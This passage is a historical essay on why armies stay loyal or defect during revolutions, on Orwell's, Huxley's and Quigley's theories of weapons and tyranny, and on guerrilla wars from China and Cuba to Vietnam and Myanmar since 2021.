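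Tilly's own conclusion is weaker than the popular rule. He thinks that military defection by no means guarantees a takeover, but that a transfer of power is unlikely if a government keeps complete control of its forces once a serious rival has appeared. Few governments facing a long rebellion keep complete control, because some of their forces usually defect. The finding that every successful rebellion had some disloyalty is less impressive because some failed ones had it too.

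Larger datasets show the same pattern, also with exceptions. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that unarmed campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security forces defected, but they recorded defections in only about half of the successful campaigns. They counted only large breakdowns in obedience, so their data would miss officers who quietly failed to pass on an order. Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif, in *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, describe armies as holding a veto and argue that protesters can seldom take sole credit for removing a ruler.

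### What moves generals

If armies matter this much, the next thing to explain is why some stay loyal. Tófalvi points out that Russell did not try to. Barany did, and grouped the influences on generals under four headings, which he ranked by their usual importance:

1. the army itself, above all how united it is;
2. the government, including how it has treated the army and what orders it gives;
3. society, including the size and make-up of the protests and how popular the revolution is;
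4. foreign influences, such as the threat of intervention or the example of a revolution next door.

Barany puts unity first because a united army will probably act as one and lose few men to defection. But a ruler cannot infer from its unity which side it will take, and it can abandon him all at once, leaving him without an army. A cohesive army in Barany's sense is therefore not necessarily intact, because an intact army must also obey the government.

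Much of his list concerns divisions that governments create or try to control. The Soviet Union sent conscripts to distant republics in mixed units and kept many Muslims in construction battalions without weapons. Bahrain's Sunni rulers make it hard for Shia citizens to become soldiers. Other rulers build a favoured guard to balance the regular army, which can backfire. Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, created a guard company in 1960 that grew to 1,200 men in six years, and regular officers came to resent him for it. Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, also had a guard devoted to him, but it briefly seized the capital in December 1960 while he was abroad.

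Barany offers no formula for adding up these influences. He thinks an analyst who knows a country well can make an educated guess about what its generals will do but should not claim to predict it. Tófalvi looked for more general patterns in movements for regime change between 1990 and 2012. She expected armies to be more loyal if they were well paid, had no stronger rival such as a paramilitary police, and recruited in ways that kept soldiers apart from society. She reports statistical support for these expectations.

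Chorley reasons that a soldier is loyal both to his superiors, who pay and promote him, and to his comrades, family and ethnic group. Orders to shoot at a crowd bring these loyalties into conflict. Conscripts serve for a few months and have no career to lose, so their superiors have less to offer them. Lotito (2018), in *Soldiers and Societies in Revolt*, argues that an army's historical relationship with the public also shapes how it responds to riots and revolutions.

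### The charge of circularity

Tilly called Russell's finding about early disloyalty her most controversial, because soldiers also desert a government once they see it is losing. He still thought the results looked solid, since she had built the timing of disloyalty into the score.

The timing of disloyalty answers the simplest form of the charge, that an army collapses after the battle is lost. It is less useful when soldiers change sides early because they expect the government to lose. Trotsky argued that soldiers try to guess who will win. If they change sides in the first month because they can see that the government is weak, the same weakness might have brought it down without them. The case would score high for early disloyalty, but that wouldn't show that disloyalty decided the outcome.

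Features of the army that existed before the revolt are better evidence. These include conscription (which Barany used), pay relative to earlier years, the presence of a rival force and the ethnic make-up of the officer corps. Tófalvi's tests are only partial evidence because they connect such features with disloyalty, not with the fall of governments.

These measures can also mislead. South Africa conscripted soldiers under apartheid, but only white men, so conscription did not connect its army with the majority. The key factor is whether soldiers come from the people they may have to shoot. Rulers who expect a revolt also have the strongest reason to fill their army with loyal men. Such armies may therefore face the most dangerous risings, which would make careful recruitment look less effective than it is.

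Commanders' estimates are made closer to the event but still before the outcome. The poll of German commanders on 9 November 1918 is a good example, although the revolution was already well advanced by then. Such estimates can be wrong, as they were in Moscow in December 1905. They are useful only if historians also collect pessimistic estimates from governments that survived.

Chorley's rule also depends on whether the army used its full strength, which has to be judged by evidence other than the outcome. The historian William Langer argued that the European revolutions of 1848 would not have happened if the authorities had handled repression competently. Tilly replied that bungling should be separated from political inhibition, and that the balance of men, weapons and supplies should be assessed as it stood beforehand. By that test, Ireland is a fair example of an army held back, because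 the limits on aircraft and martial law were recorded during the war. Palermo is much less clear, because Lanza had the men, the guns and permission to use them, and his defeat is the main evidence that he did not use his full strength.

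## Orwell in 1945 on costly weapons and tyranny

George Orwell asked who could get the best weapons of their day, whereas Chorley studied armies that already had them and asked why some failed to use them fully. Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb* appeared in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, ten weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima. He complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons, but hardly anyone had asked how difficult the bomb was to make.

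When the atomic bomb was still a rumour, many people believed that almost anybody could build one once physicists had split the atom. Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have returned the world to barbarism, but might also have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb was in fact extremely expensive and that only three or four countries could make it.

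### The rule and the forecast

Orwell argued that costly weapons favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones favour the common people. He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

Orwell thought the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it was fairly efficient and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. It allowed Boers, Bulgarians, Ethiopians, Moroccans and even Tibetans to fight for independence, sometimes successfully. In his view, every later advance had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries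 over the rest. By his count, five states could wage large-scale war in 1939, and only three could in 1945.

Orwell expected the bomb to complete this trend. He thought two or three super-states would tacitly agree not to use it on one another and would keep it as a threat against people who could not retaliate. This might rob exploited classes and peoples of "all power to revolt". He took his map of the super-states from *The Managerial Revolution*, a 1941 book by the American writer James Burnham. In *Future of Socialism* (1947) he again described super-states that no internal rebellion could overthrow, which he called the worst possibility, and he thought they might last for thousands of years.

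Orwell allowed for exceptions, and he thought the trend might be reversed by a weapon or method of fighting that did not depend on huge concentrations of industry. Guerrilla war is an obvious candidate, and cheap drones may be another.

In October 1945 Orwell predicted, from a trend in weapons, an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". Seven months later, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), he gave reasons to doubt such a forecast. He accused Burnham of always predicting that whatever was happening would continue, though his own forecast had also extended a current trend. He wrote that a slave empire would not endure, and that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish. His reasons had little to do with weapons. He thought slavery was no longer a stable basis for society, and that rulers who could ignore public opinion were more likely to make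 enormous mistakes, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting.

### What the bomb adds against a rising

When a rising breaks out in a capital, the government's ministries, its supporters and its soldiers' families are in the same city as the rebels. The government cannot use an atomic bomb there without destroying what it is trying to keep, and the crowd knows this, so threatening to use one has little effect. An atomic bomb also cannot clear a single street or guard a power station. The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender collected data on arms to study repression, and they included only conventional weapons. Their paper *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025) explains that they also left out ballistic missiles because governments rarely use them at home.

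France and South Africa both had the atomic bomb, but it did little to help their governments against their own subjects. France exploded its first device in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, during its war against Algerian nationalists. In April 1961 French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating, and three days later the government set off its fourth device in the Sahara. Some historians suspect it did so to keep the device out of the generals' hands. Algeria became independent the next year. South Africa's white government secretly built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and gave up power after the election of 1994.

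Orwell was probably thinking of a super-state threatening a distant colony. That threat is more believable than a threat to bomb its own offices, but no nuclear power has carried it out. The tanks and aircraft on his list were far more useful for repression. When Hungarians rebelled in 1956, the Soviet Union retook Budapest with tanks.

### The musket, the rifle and the battleship

The musket was less important to the American and French revolutions than Orwell supposed. American gunsmiths could make muskets, but the rebels had very little gunpowder of their own and imported most of what they used, much of it from France. In Paris on 14 July 1789, the crowd took about 30,000 muskets from the Invalides, a military hospital with an arsenal, then went to the Bastille for powder. Because the crowd took its arms from the king's stores, the price of a musket hardly mattered.

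His rifle-armed peoples had mixed fortunes:

- The Boers beat the British in 1881 and regained their self-government. They lost the war of 1899 to 1902, although Britain needed more than 400,000 soldiers to win it.
- The Bulgarians rose in April 1876, and Ottoman forces crushed them within weeks. The Russian army freed them two years later.
- The Ethiopians defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896, but they fought for an emperor with almost unlimited power. Italy returned in 1935 with bombers and poison gas and took the capital in seven months.
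- The Moroccans of the Rif mountains routed a Spanish army in 1921 and captured thousands of its rifles. By 1926 France and Spain had defeated them with aircraft, gas and a far larger army.

The Moroccan and Ethiopian wars support Orwell's remark that a simple weapon helps the weak so long as there is no answer to it, because the rifle became much less useful once the other side had aircraft. But he was mistaken to treat national independence and popular government as the same. Cheap rifles could help an emperor keep foreigners out without giving his subjects any say in how he ruled.

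Despots also thrived when weapons were cheap. Louis XIV of France and Frederick the Great of Prussia ruled with musket armies. The longbow was a commoner's weapon in fourteenth-century England, yet the monarchy survived the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. A chapter on weapons and legitimacy republished by the Independent Institute (1983) quotes a contemporary who saw rebels with sticks, rusty swords and bows reddened by age and smoke. According to the same chapter, most peasants in China could not afford a bow. A weapon can therefore be cheap in one society and costly in another, so Orwell's two lists are less fixed than they seem.

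Democracies have had costly weapons too. Britain had the world's largest fleet of battleships while it extended the vote to nearly all adults between 1884 and 1928. Ancient Athens is even harder to reconcile with Orwell's rule. Hariri and Wingender note that Aristotle associated cavalry with oligarchy, infantry with moderate democracy and galleys with radical democracy. The trireme, the standard Greek war galley, was among the most expensive weapons of its time, but each one needed about 170 rowers, and Athens recruited many of them from its poorer citizens. The city could not easily ignore people on whom its navy depended. This suggests that the number of people needed to operate a weapon matters separately from its price. Battleships were expensive, but each needed hundreds of sailors, who could refuse orders, as the German stokers did in 1918.

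### The end of the colonial empires

Orwell thought the bomb would make the outlook for subject peoples "still more hopeless". Over the next thirty years, about eighty colonies and other dependent territories became independent, including India in 1947, Indonesia in 1949, Ghana in 1957 and seventeen African countries in 1960. Largely as a result, the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 144 at the end of 1975.

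Having the atomic bomb did not help a country keep its empire. Britain tested one in 1952 and gave up most of its remaining colonies over the next fifteen years. Portugal never had one and held on to its large African colonies until 1974, when officers who were tired of fighting there overthrew its government.

These figures refute the forecast, but they do not show that rebels could beat modern weapons. Most colonies negotiated their independence. Britain and the Netherlands were short of money after the Second World War, and the United States pressed the Dutch to leave Indonesia by threatening to cut their aid. The British historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *Vietnam and the Dynamics of Guerrilla War*, notes that guerrillas lost in Malaya and Kenya, where too few people in the countryside supported them. Malaya still became independent in 1957 and Kenya in 1963. Orwell had assumed that an empire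 able to hold a colony by force would keep doing so, but even after a military victory, the colonial government had to rule an unwilling population and pay the expense of doing so.

Orwell was writing about super-states, though, and most of these colonies belonged to declining middle-sized powers, so the Soviet Union is a fairer test. Its tanks put down risings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, so for more than forty years his forecast for Eastern Europe looked right. Then the communist governments there fell in 1989, and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke into fifteen states while it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. In *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013), Michael Hiltzik remarks that Orwell, like everyone else in 1945, had not considered what would happen when a super-state collapsed. That is true of the *Tribune*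 essay, but by May 1946 Orwell was predicting that the Soviet regime would have to change or perish.

### Huxley's way round the tank

The novelist Aldous Huxley accepted the claim about weapons but drew a different conclusion from it. In *Science, Liberty and Peace* (1946 in the United States, 1947 in Britain), he wrote that the tank, the flame-thrower and the bomber had "made nonsense of the old techniques of popular revolt". He added that liberty had once depended partly on governments being inefficient, and that new transport and communications had made the police far stronger. He thought that in 1848 a sporting gun had been a match for a soldier's musket and a barricade had been enough protection against cannon, but that a century later people with rifles and grenades were bound to lose to a government with tanks and planes. The rebels' defeat in June 1848 shows that he overstated their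 chances that year.

Huxley reasoned that the many would have to resist the few in some field where better technology gave no advantage. Where governments kept to democratic rules, people could vote, strike and petition. Elsewhere, he saw hope only in the nonviolent direct action that Mohandas Gandhi had organised in South Africa and India under the name *satyagraha*. It required discipline and a willingness to suffer without hitting back.

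He expected readers to object that Gandhi's method would fail against a ruthless government, and he admitted that this "may very well be the case". Even then, he argued, people would be no worse off materially than if they had submitted or fought and lost, and probably better off morally. This is reasonable for people who would have fought and lost, but much weaker for those who would have submitted, because a ruthless government usually does more harm to people who defy it than to people who keep quiet.

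Huxley's main Western example was the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, where workers and officials refused to cooperate with French and Belgian occupiers in 1923. The government in Berlin called for the resistance and paid the strikers by printing money, then gave up that September as the currency collapsed. Huxley, however, called the movement spontaneous and blamed its collapse on a lack of preparation. The episode still supports his argument, because the occupiers had all the weapons but could not make the mines run normally. It also shows that refusal brings hardship and that people can keep it up only while someone supports them.

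Orwell assumed that a revolution failed if the rebels lost in combat. Huxley agreed that they would lose in combat but denied that they had to fight, so his argument holds even if tanks are unbeatable.

### Quigley's amateurs and specialists

The American historian Carroll Quigley made Orwell's loose contrast easier to measure. In his posthumous *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), he divided weapons into "amateur" and "specialist". An ordinary man could buy an amateur weapon with a year's savings or less and master it in weeks or months. A specialist weapon is expensive and takes long training. Orwell had also mentioned simplicity, but he mostly meant how easy a weapon was to make, while Quigley meant how easy it was to use. The longbow meets Orwell's standard but not Quigley's, because a good archer needed years of practice.

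Quigley's golden age of amateur weapons was about 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than a hundred dollars and no government had anything better. He matched such periods with forms of government across Western history:

| Dominant weapons | Prevailing politics |
|---|---|
| Amateur, to 3000 BC | Democratic, to 2500 BC |
| Specialist, 3000–600 BC | Authoritarian, 2500–500 BC |
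| Amateur, 600–400 BC | Democratic, 500–350 BC |
| Specialist, 400 BC–AD 1780 | Authoritarian, 350 BC–AD 1830 |
| Amateur, 1780–1917 | Democratic, 1830–1934 |
| Specialist, from 1917 | Authoritarian, from 1934 |

The apparently regular pattern consists of only six periods, and the first two specialist periods each lasted more than two thousand years. Quigley also allowed politics to lag behind weapons by seventeen years to five centuries, which makes a match easy to find. The last row fits the evidence poorly, because Western Europe has been mostly democratic since 1945 even though its armies have had jets and tanks.

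Quigley and Orwell disagreed about early firearms. Quigley thought guns remained expensive and difficult to use for more than four hundred years after 1350. A table in Harry Hogan's foreword to Quigley's book, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, pairs muskets with dynastic monarchy from 1520 to 1800. Most of the musket age, which Orwell considered democratic, thus falls in a period that Quigley counted as authoritarian, although both men connected the American Revolution with cheap guns.

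In a 1972 lecture, *The Mythology of American Democracy*, Quigley said that the United States had democracy because around 1880 "no minority could make a majority obey". He warned that this blunt answer was not the whole truth. It does not account for Mississippi and South Carolina, where Black citizens were a majority and many owned guns. In 1875 and 1876, armed groups from the white minority used terror to drive the Republicans, whom most Black voters supported, from power in both states. They succeeded because they were better organised, many had fought in the Civil War, and the federal government did little to stop them.

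Quigley was more careful in his book, where he listed organisation, morale, communications and transport alongside weapons as elements of force. He also separated weapons that kill from weapons that make people obey. A policeman can vary how hard he uses a baton, so he can push a prisoner into a vehicle with it. A man with a rifle can threaten to shoot the prisoner or shoot him, but neither puts him in the vehicle if he refuses. Quigley thought the Americans had made a similar mistake in Vietnam by counting the people they killed while leaving the organisation of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, working.

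Like Orwell, he thought the trend could turn. In a 1961 passage that the Independent Institute chapter uses as its epigraph, he hoped for new weapons and tactics so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could make weapons of mass destruction futile.

### A statistical test, and what is left of the rule

In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender quoted Orwell's rule and tested a version of it on all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. They recorded when each country adopted each of 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, and counted how many it had. They found that, at a given level of income, autocracies with better arms than the median were half as likely to become democratic. Resistance to a government made democracy more likely only where weapons had not outpaced economic development.

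Rulers who fear a revolt may buy more weapons, so a simple comparison could mislead. *Jumping the Gun* (2023), their main paper on the subject, therefore predicts each country's arms from what other countries had adopted, giving nearer countries more weight. In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) found that the main results largely held when they gave newer weapons more weight or left out individual countries, decades and regions. They were less sure that the predictor was unrelated to income, trade and war, any of which might affect democracy apart from their link to weapons. The study also cannot support Orwell's forecast for subject peoples, because its data include colonies only after independence.

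Hariri and Wingender's findings support Orwell's pessimism about modern arms more than his explanation of it. They point out that a tank costs far more than a musket but destroys more per dollar and per soldier. In Scientia's *Asger Wingender and Jacob Hariri*, Wingender says that "ever cheaper and more effective" arms let autocrats manage with less money and fewer loyal men. On this account, modern weapons help despots partly because they are good value for anyone who can afford them.

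Orwell was right that the price of weapons affects who can fight. Engels's workers could not have bought artillery, whereas the Boers could buy good rifles and inflicted heavy losses on Britain before they were defeated. But price does not determine whether soldiers and subjects will obey. The French and British governments could always outspend their colonial subjects and still lost their cooperation. A ruler who buys tanks also needs crews willing to drive them at crowds.

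## Armed rebellions against modern armies since 1945

Few rebels since 1945 could afford the tanks and bombers that Orwell called tyrannical weapons, but some defeated or outlasted armies that had plenty of both. Most relied on guerrilla war and tried to keep fighting for longer than the government could bear.

The Chinese Communists won the largest of these wars. *Wars of the Third Kind* (Rice, 1990) cites an estimate that the Nationalist government began the civil war with five times as many combat troops and rifles, nearly all the heavy equipment and the only air force. In December 1946 its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, told the American envoy George Marshall that he could exterminate the Communist forces within months. Less than three years later the Communists held the whole mainland. By then they were fighting as a regular army, largely with Japanese and American weapons.

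### Getting round the weapons gap

Hobsbawm tried to explain such results in *Vietnam and the Dynamics of Guerrilla War*, written in 1965 as American combat troops were arriving in Vietnam. Green Left's *Some glimpses of revolutionary insight*, a review of the book that reprinted the essay, credits him with foreseeing the American failure ten years before the war ended. Hobsbawm thought the United States was relying entirely on its industry, which could supply more machinery and explosives for a war than any other country's, but guerrillas can make much of that advantage useless.

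Rebels begin by avoiding open battle, where a bomber or a tank would have a clear target. They gather to attack a patrol or police post that they briefly outnumber, then scatter before help arrives. The army cannot know where the next attack will come, so most of its soldiers end up guarding bridges, towns and railways. The rebels also escape Beissinger's proximity dilemma for a time, because they can build their forces in mountains or forests far from the government's best troops.

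Between attacks, guerrillas depend on the population. Hobsbawm compared the guerrilla to Robin Hood, who is safe as long as no peasant gives him away and many tell him where the soldiers are. Villagers also supply food and recruits. The army has enough firepower to kill the rebels but does not know whom to shoot. Punishing whole villages may frighten them into submission or drive them to join the rebels.

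Hobsbawm thought guerrillas got much of their weaponry, and probably most of it early on, by capturing, buying or stealing it from the government, so a weakly held outpost can be a source of rifles. He went too far in dismissing the importance of foreign supplies as "Pentagon folklore". Captured rifles can keep a small band going, but rebels who want heavy guns or anti-aircraft weapons usually need a friendly government, preferably one across a land border where they can also rest and train.

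The war ends when the government decides that fighting on would do it more harm than giving way, or when its soldiers decide this first. Hobsbawm also described an ending in which the guerrillas grow into an army and win open battles.

In his view, the tactics were mostly old, but rebels could now find mass support across a whole country by appealing to the poor against the rich or to everyone against a foreign ruler. Like the intact-army argument, this explanation risks being circular, because historians often infer popular support from the rebels' victory, and few governments at war allow anyone to measure it beforehand.

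### Cuba: an army that dissolved

Fidel Castro sailed from Mexico in November 1956 with about eighty men to overthrow the dictator Fulgencio Batista. According to *Cuban Revolution 1956–59* (Rhodes 2023), a case study for the US Army War College, the army attacked them within days, and only about twenty reached the Sierra Maestra mountains. Batista had about 30,000 soldiers but kept more than half of his security forces in the cities.

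In the summer of 1958, the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista sent roughly 10,000 men into the mountains against a few hundred of Fidel Castro's guerrillas. The rebels ambushed the columns on narrow tracks and, by Castro's count, captured about 500 weapons. They also took more than 400 prisoners and handed them to the Red Cross unharmed. This gave other soldiers a good reason to surrender, since they could expect to survive.

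Rebel columns then marched into the middle of the island. The CIA's *Developments in Cuba Since Mid-November* reported at the time that the government had arrested many army officers in late November, some for conspiracy and others for refusing to keep fighting. By 27 December, according to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958), the army commander in Santiago, the second-largest city, was under pressure to give up the city. On 29 December, soldiers on an armoured train full of weapons surrendered to Ernesto "Che" Guevara's men at Santa Clara, and Batista fled early on 1 January 1959.

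Analysts at the US State Department then reviewed their government's last intelligence estimate. It had noted that the Cuban army would need a lot of equipment but had missed the army's greatest deficiency, its "lack of will to fight", which the analysts considered the main cause of the collapse. Rhodes blames Batista's use of torture and violence, which spread disloyalty through all ranks. Verso Books' *Prologue to the Cuban Revolution, Pt. III* traces the army's weakness as an institution to 1933, when Batista led a sergeants' revolt that destroyed the old officer corps without putting anything stable in its place. The United States stopped arms shipments in March 1958, and in December its ambassador told Batista that Washington no longer supported his government.

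Cuba fits Chorley's thesis that an army's conduct decides a revolution, but it fits poorly with the view that disloyalty must come before military defeat. Signs of collapse in the army multiplied after its summer offensive failed. Guerrillas with rifles had beaten part of the army in the mountains, and their victory helped persuade the rest that Batista would lose.

In *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960), Guevara argued that popular forces can win a war against an army, and that rebels need not wait for the right conditions because a rising can create them. Guevara (1963) repeated both lessons, but added that guerrilla war is impossible without the support of peasants and workers. In 1966 he went to Bolivia to start a rising with about fifty fighters. No local peasants joined, and in October 1967 American-trained Bolivian soldiers captured and shot him. Kamrava (2019), in *From Rebellion to Revolution*,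 treats Bolivia as proof that a revolution without enough recruits will fail, however committed its leaders are.

### Algeria: an undefeated army that went home

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war against French rule on 1 November 1954 with a few hundred armed men, many carrying hunting guns. Within two years France had about 400,000 soldiers in Algeria. In 1957 paratroopers broke the FLN's bombing network in Algiers through mass arrests and torture. That September the army finished the Morice Line, an electric fence with minefields along the Tunisian border, which cut the guerrillas off from most of their weapons and from thousands of trained fighters. From 1959 General Maurice Challe sent troops in helicopters through one mountain range after another. By 1960 the FLN had lost perhaps half its fighters inside the country, and more Algerian Muslims were serving with the French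 than with the rebels.

France still left Algeria. It had sent conscripts from ordinary French families to fight the war, and reports of torture divided the public. In December 1960, huge crowds carried FLN flags through Algiers, three years after the army had supposedly pacified the city. The next month, French voters approved self-determination for Algeria by three to one. France and the FLN signed a settlement in March 1962.

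French soldiers did disobey their officers in April 1961, though not to help the rebels. Generals who opposed negotiation had revolted, and President de Gaulle appealed to the troops in a broadcast that conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Many refused to follow the officers who had joined the revolt, and it collapsed within days. Their refusal left de Gaulle free to end a war that the army was winning.

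Algeria is harder to reconcile with Chorley's claim than Ireland was. The French used aircraft, artillery, napalm and helicopters for years, so it is hard to argue that they held back. They could not, however, invade Tunisia. When French planes bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet in February 1958 and killed about seventy people, the outcry abroad forced Paris to accept British and American mediation. Even with this restriction, the FLN's units inside Algeria were losing. The rebels never beat the army, so Chorley's narrow claim holds for the fighting, but it would not have predicted that the FLN would govern Algeria afterwards.

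### Vietnam: guerrillas who became an army

The Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, fought the French from 1946. After the Communists won in China, they gave the Viet Minh artillery, trucks and training. In late 1953 the French occupied a remote valley at Dien Bien Phu, partly to draw the Viet Minh into an open battle that French firepower would win. The Viet Minh general Vo Nguyen Giap had thousands of porters and soldiers haul heavy guns into the surrounding hills and dig them in, which gave his forces stronger artillery than the French had there. The guns closed the airstrip, and the garrison surrendered in May 1954.

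The Americans sent a far larger force to defend South Vietnam, peaking at 543,000 troops in 1969. Over the whole war, their aircraft dropped more than twice as many tons of bombs on Indochina as they had in the Second World War. The National Liberation Front (NLF), the South's communist guerrillas, could still choose when to fight, and North Vietnam sent men, along with Soviet and Chinese weapons, to replace losses.

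In January 1968, during the Tet holiday, the NLF and North Vietnamese troops attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. They hoped to set off a general uprising, but none came, and they suffered severe losses. *Tet offensive*, an account in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, accepts that the offensive achieved few of its aims but argues that the scale of the attacks convinced Americans that the war was unwinnable. This probably gives Tet too much credit, because by October 1967 more Americans already told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake than said it had not. Still, in March 1968 President Lyndon Johnson limited the bombing of the North and announced that he would not seek re-election.

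Later in the Vietnam War, American soldiers deserted in large numbers, avoided combat and sometimes killed their own officers. This breakdown probably did not cause the American defeat, since President Richard Nixon began bringing troops home in mid-1969, before the worst of the indiscipline.

Guerrillas had worn down the Americans, whose last combat troops left in 1973. North Vietnam's regular army had already tried to win with tanks in 1972, and American bombers had helped to stop it. When it attacked again in 1975, the United States sent no bombers, and Congress had cut South Vietnam's aid. The South Vietnamese army collapsed within two months of the attack, after a badly planned retreat, and North Vietnam's regular army entered the capital, Saigon, with tanks on 30 April.

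### Rulers who can leave and rulers who cannot

France remained a rich, self-governing country after losing Algeria. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that large states lose small wars because the rebels have everything at stake, while the foreign power has other priorities and an impatient public. Rebels facing a foreign ruler only have to convince it that the war is not worth continuing.

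A government fighting rebels in its own country cannot withdraw its forces as a foreign power can. A dictator may escape by plane, as Batista did, but most of his officers and supporters must stay and face the winners. In 1992 Algeria's army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, and armed groups took to the same mountains that the FLN had used. The war killed perhaps 150,000 people over the next decade, several times France's military losses in the war of independence. The generals did not give way, and the rebels lost.

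Modern armies have crushed other rebellions too, some for domestic governments and some for foreign ones:

| Rebellion | Ruler | What went against the rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1946–49 | Domestic | The army had American weapons and money, and Yugoslavia closed its border to the rebels |
| Philippines, 1946–54 | Domestic | The government disciplined its troops and captured rebel leaders |
| Malaya, 1948–60 | British | Few Malays joined, and the British moved about 500,000 people into guarded villages |
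| Kenya, 1952–60 | British | Few people outside the Kikuyu joined, and the British put tens of thousands in camps |
| Sri Lanka, 1983–2009 | Domestic | The Tamil Tigers split, and the navy sank the ships that supplied them |

As Hobsbawm pointed out, the Malayan guerrillas came almost entirely from the Chinese minority, so they could not hide among most of the rural population.

Rice was a diplomat in Manila during the Philippine government's war against the Huks, former anti-Japanese guerrillas under Communist leadership. In 1950 he helped draft an embassy report warning that the government would keep losing ground as long as its constabulary stole food, abused women and shot up country towns. Ramon Magsaysay, a former guerrilla, became defence secretary that September. Soon afterwards, a raid in Manila captured several Communist leaders and many documents, and the rebellion began to decline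 in 1951. The army had already been better armed than the Huks, so its later success probably came from better discipline and information.

Governments can take years to defeat even weak rebels. In *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), a book excerpt published by Army Times, the political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton notes that Britain took twelve years to defeat the small, isolated and unpopular Malayan guerrillas. The United States spent twelve years and more than $4 billion helping El Salvador's government, which never defeated its rebels militarily.

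Rebels also defeated some domestic governments, which could not withdraw as a foreign army could. They took the capital in Nicaragua in 1979, Uganda in 1986 and Ethiopia in 1991, even though Ethiopia had one of the largest armies in Africa. In Afghanistan, the Taliban outlasted the Americans and overran the government's army within a few weeks in 2021, much as North Vietnam had done in South Vietnam in 1975.

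### Lyall and Wilson on two centuries of insurgencies

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), the political scientist Jason Lyall and the US Army officer Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels used guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Governments won about four in five of these wars before the First World War but only about two in five afterwards. If new weapons had simply strengthened governments, their share of victories should have risen.

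Their explanation is that modern armies know too little about the people around them. Nineteenth-century soldiers travelled on foot or horseback and got their food locally, so they dealt with villagers every day. A mechanised army brings its fuel and food from far away, lives in large bases and patrols in vehicles. Its soldiers find it harder to tell rebels from bystanders, or to reward and punish the right people, and their mistakes create more rebels. The RAF had the same problem in Iraq in the 1920s, so it sent officers to live among the tribes.

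Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers an army had for each vehicle. The fewer soldiers per vehicle, the more likely the government was to lose. Governments also did worse if they were foreign occupiers or if the rebels had outside support.

They then compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne had fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division, and it gathered better information. The comparison ties the argument to what soldiers did each day, but it is weak evidence by itself because the 4th Infantry Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home town and Wilson had served as a planner with the 101st.

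A larger weakness of the long-run comparison is that armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades that colonial rule lost its legitimacy, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) rejects explanations based on how armies were organised or how deadly and motivated the rebels were, and looks to the history of colonial rule for the cause of the decline in government victories. Many nineteenth-century government victories were in colonial wars, so they are a poor baseline for a modern government fighting its own people.

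If mechanised armies cannot identify rebels, they should kill more civilians. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl 2023) tested this by comparing the number of armoured vehicles per hundred ground soldiers with deliberate killings of civilians in wars from 1989 to 2016. Governments with more armoured vehicles per soldier killed neither more nor fewer civilians, but the rebels fighting them killed more. Mehrl suggests that armour gives governments more fighting power but less information, and that these two effects may cancel out in the number of civilians governments kill. In this interpretation, rebels under greater military pressure attack civilians to get supplies and stop them from informing.

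Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared American and British units as they rotated through Iraq, and concluded that counting a unit's vehicles is not enough without looking at how the unit uses them. Van Wie describes this work in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*.

Lyall and Wilson's figures are strong evidence against the idea that better weapons make governments safe from guerrillas. They are less informative about revolution, because a government counts as having failed to win if it concedes some of the rebels' demands or abandons a colony, and it can do either without falling from power at home.

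### Myanmar since 2021

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government. Security forces killed more than 500 people in the first two months of protests, and most soldiers and police kept obeying orders. The army houses many soldiers and their families in compounds apart from civilians. A few thousand soldiers and police deserted over the following years, too few to make the army collapse.

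Some protesters went to the border regions, where ethnic minority armies had fought the government for decades, and trained there to form new People's Defence Forces. Many started with single-shot hunting guns made by village smiths. Others built the FGC-9, a small carbine that a gun enthusiast in Germany had designed for people who cannot buy firearms. Its makers 3D-print many of the parts in plastic and get the rest from hardware shops. These guns were poor weapons against assault rifles, but they could be enough to ambush soldiers and capture better weapons. As fighters got captured and smuggled rifles, they stopped using the printed guns.

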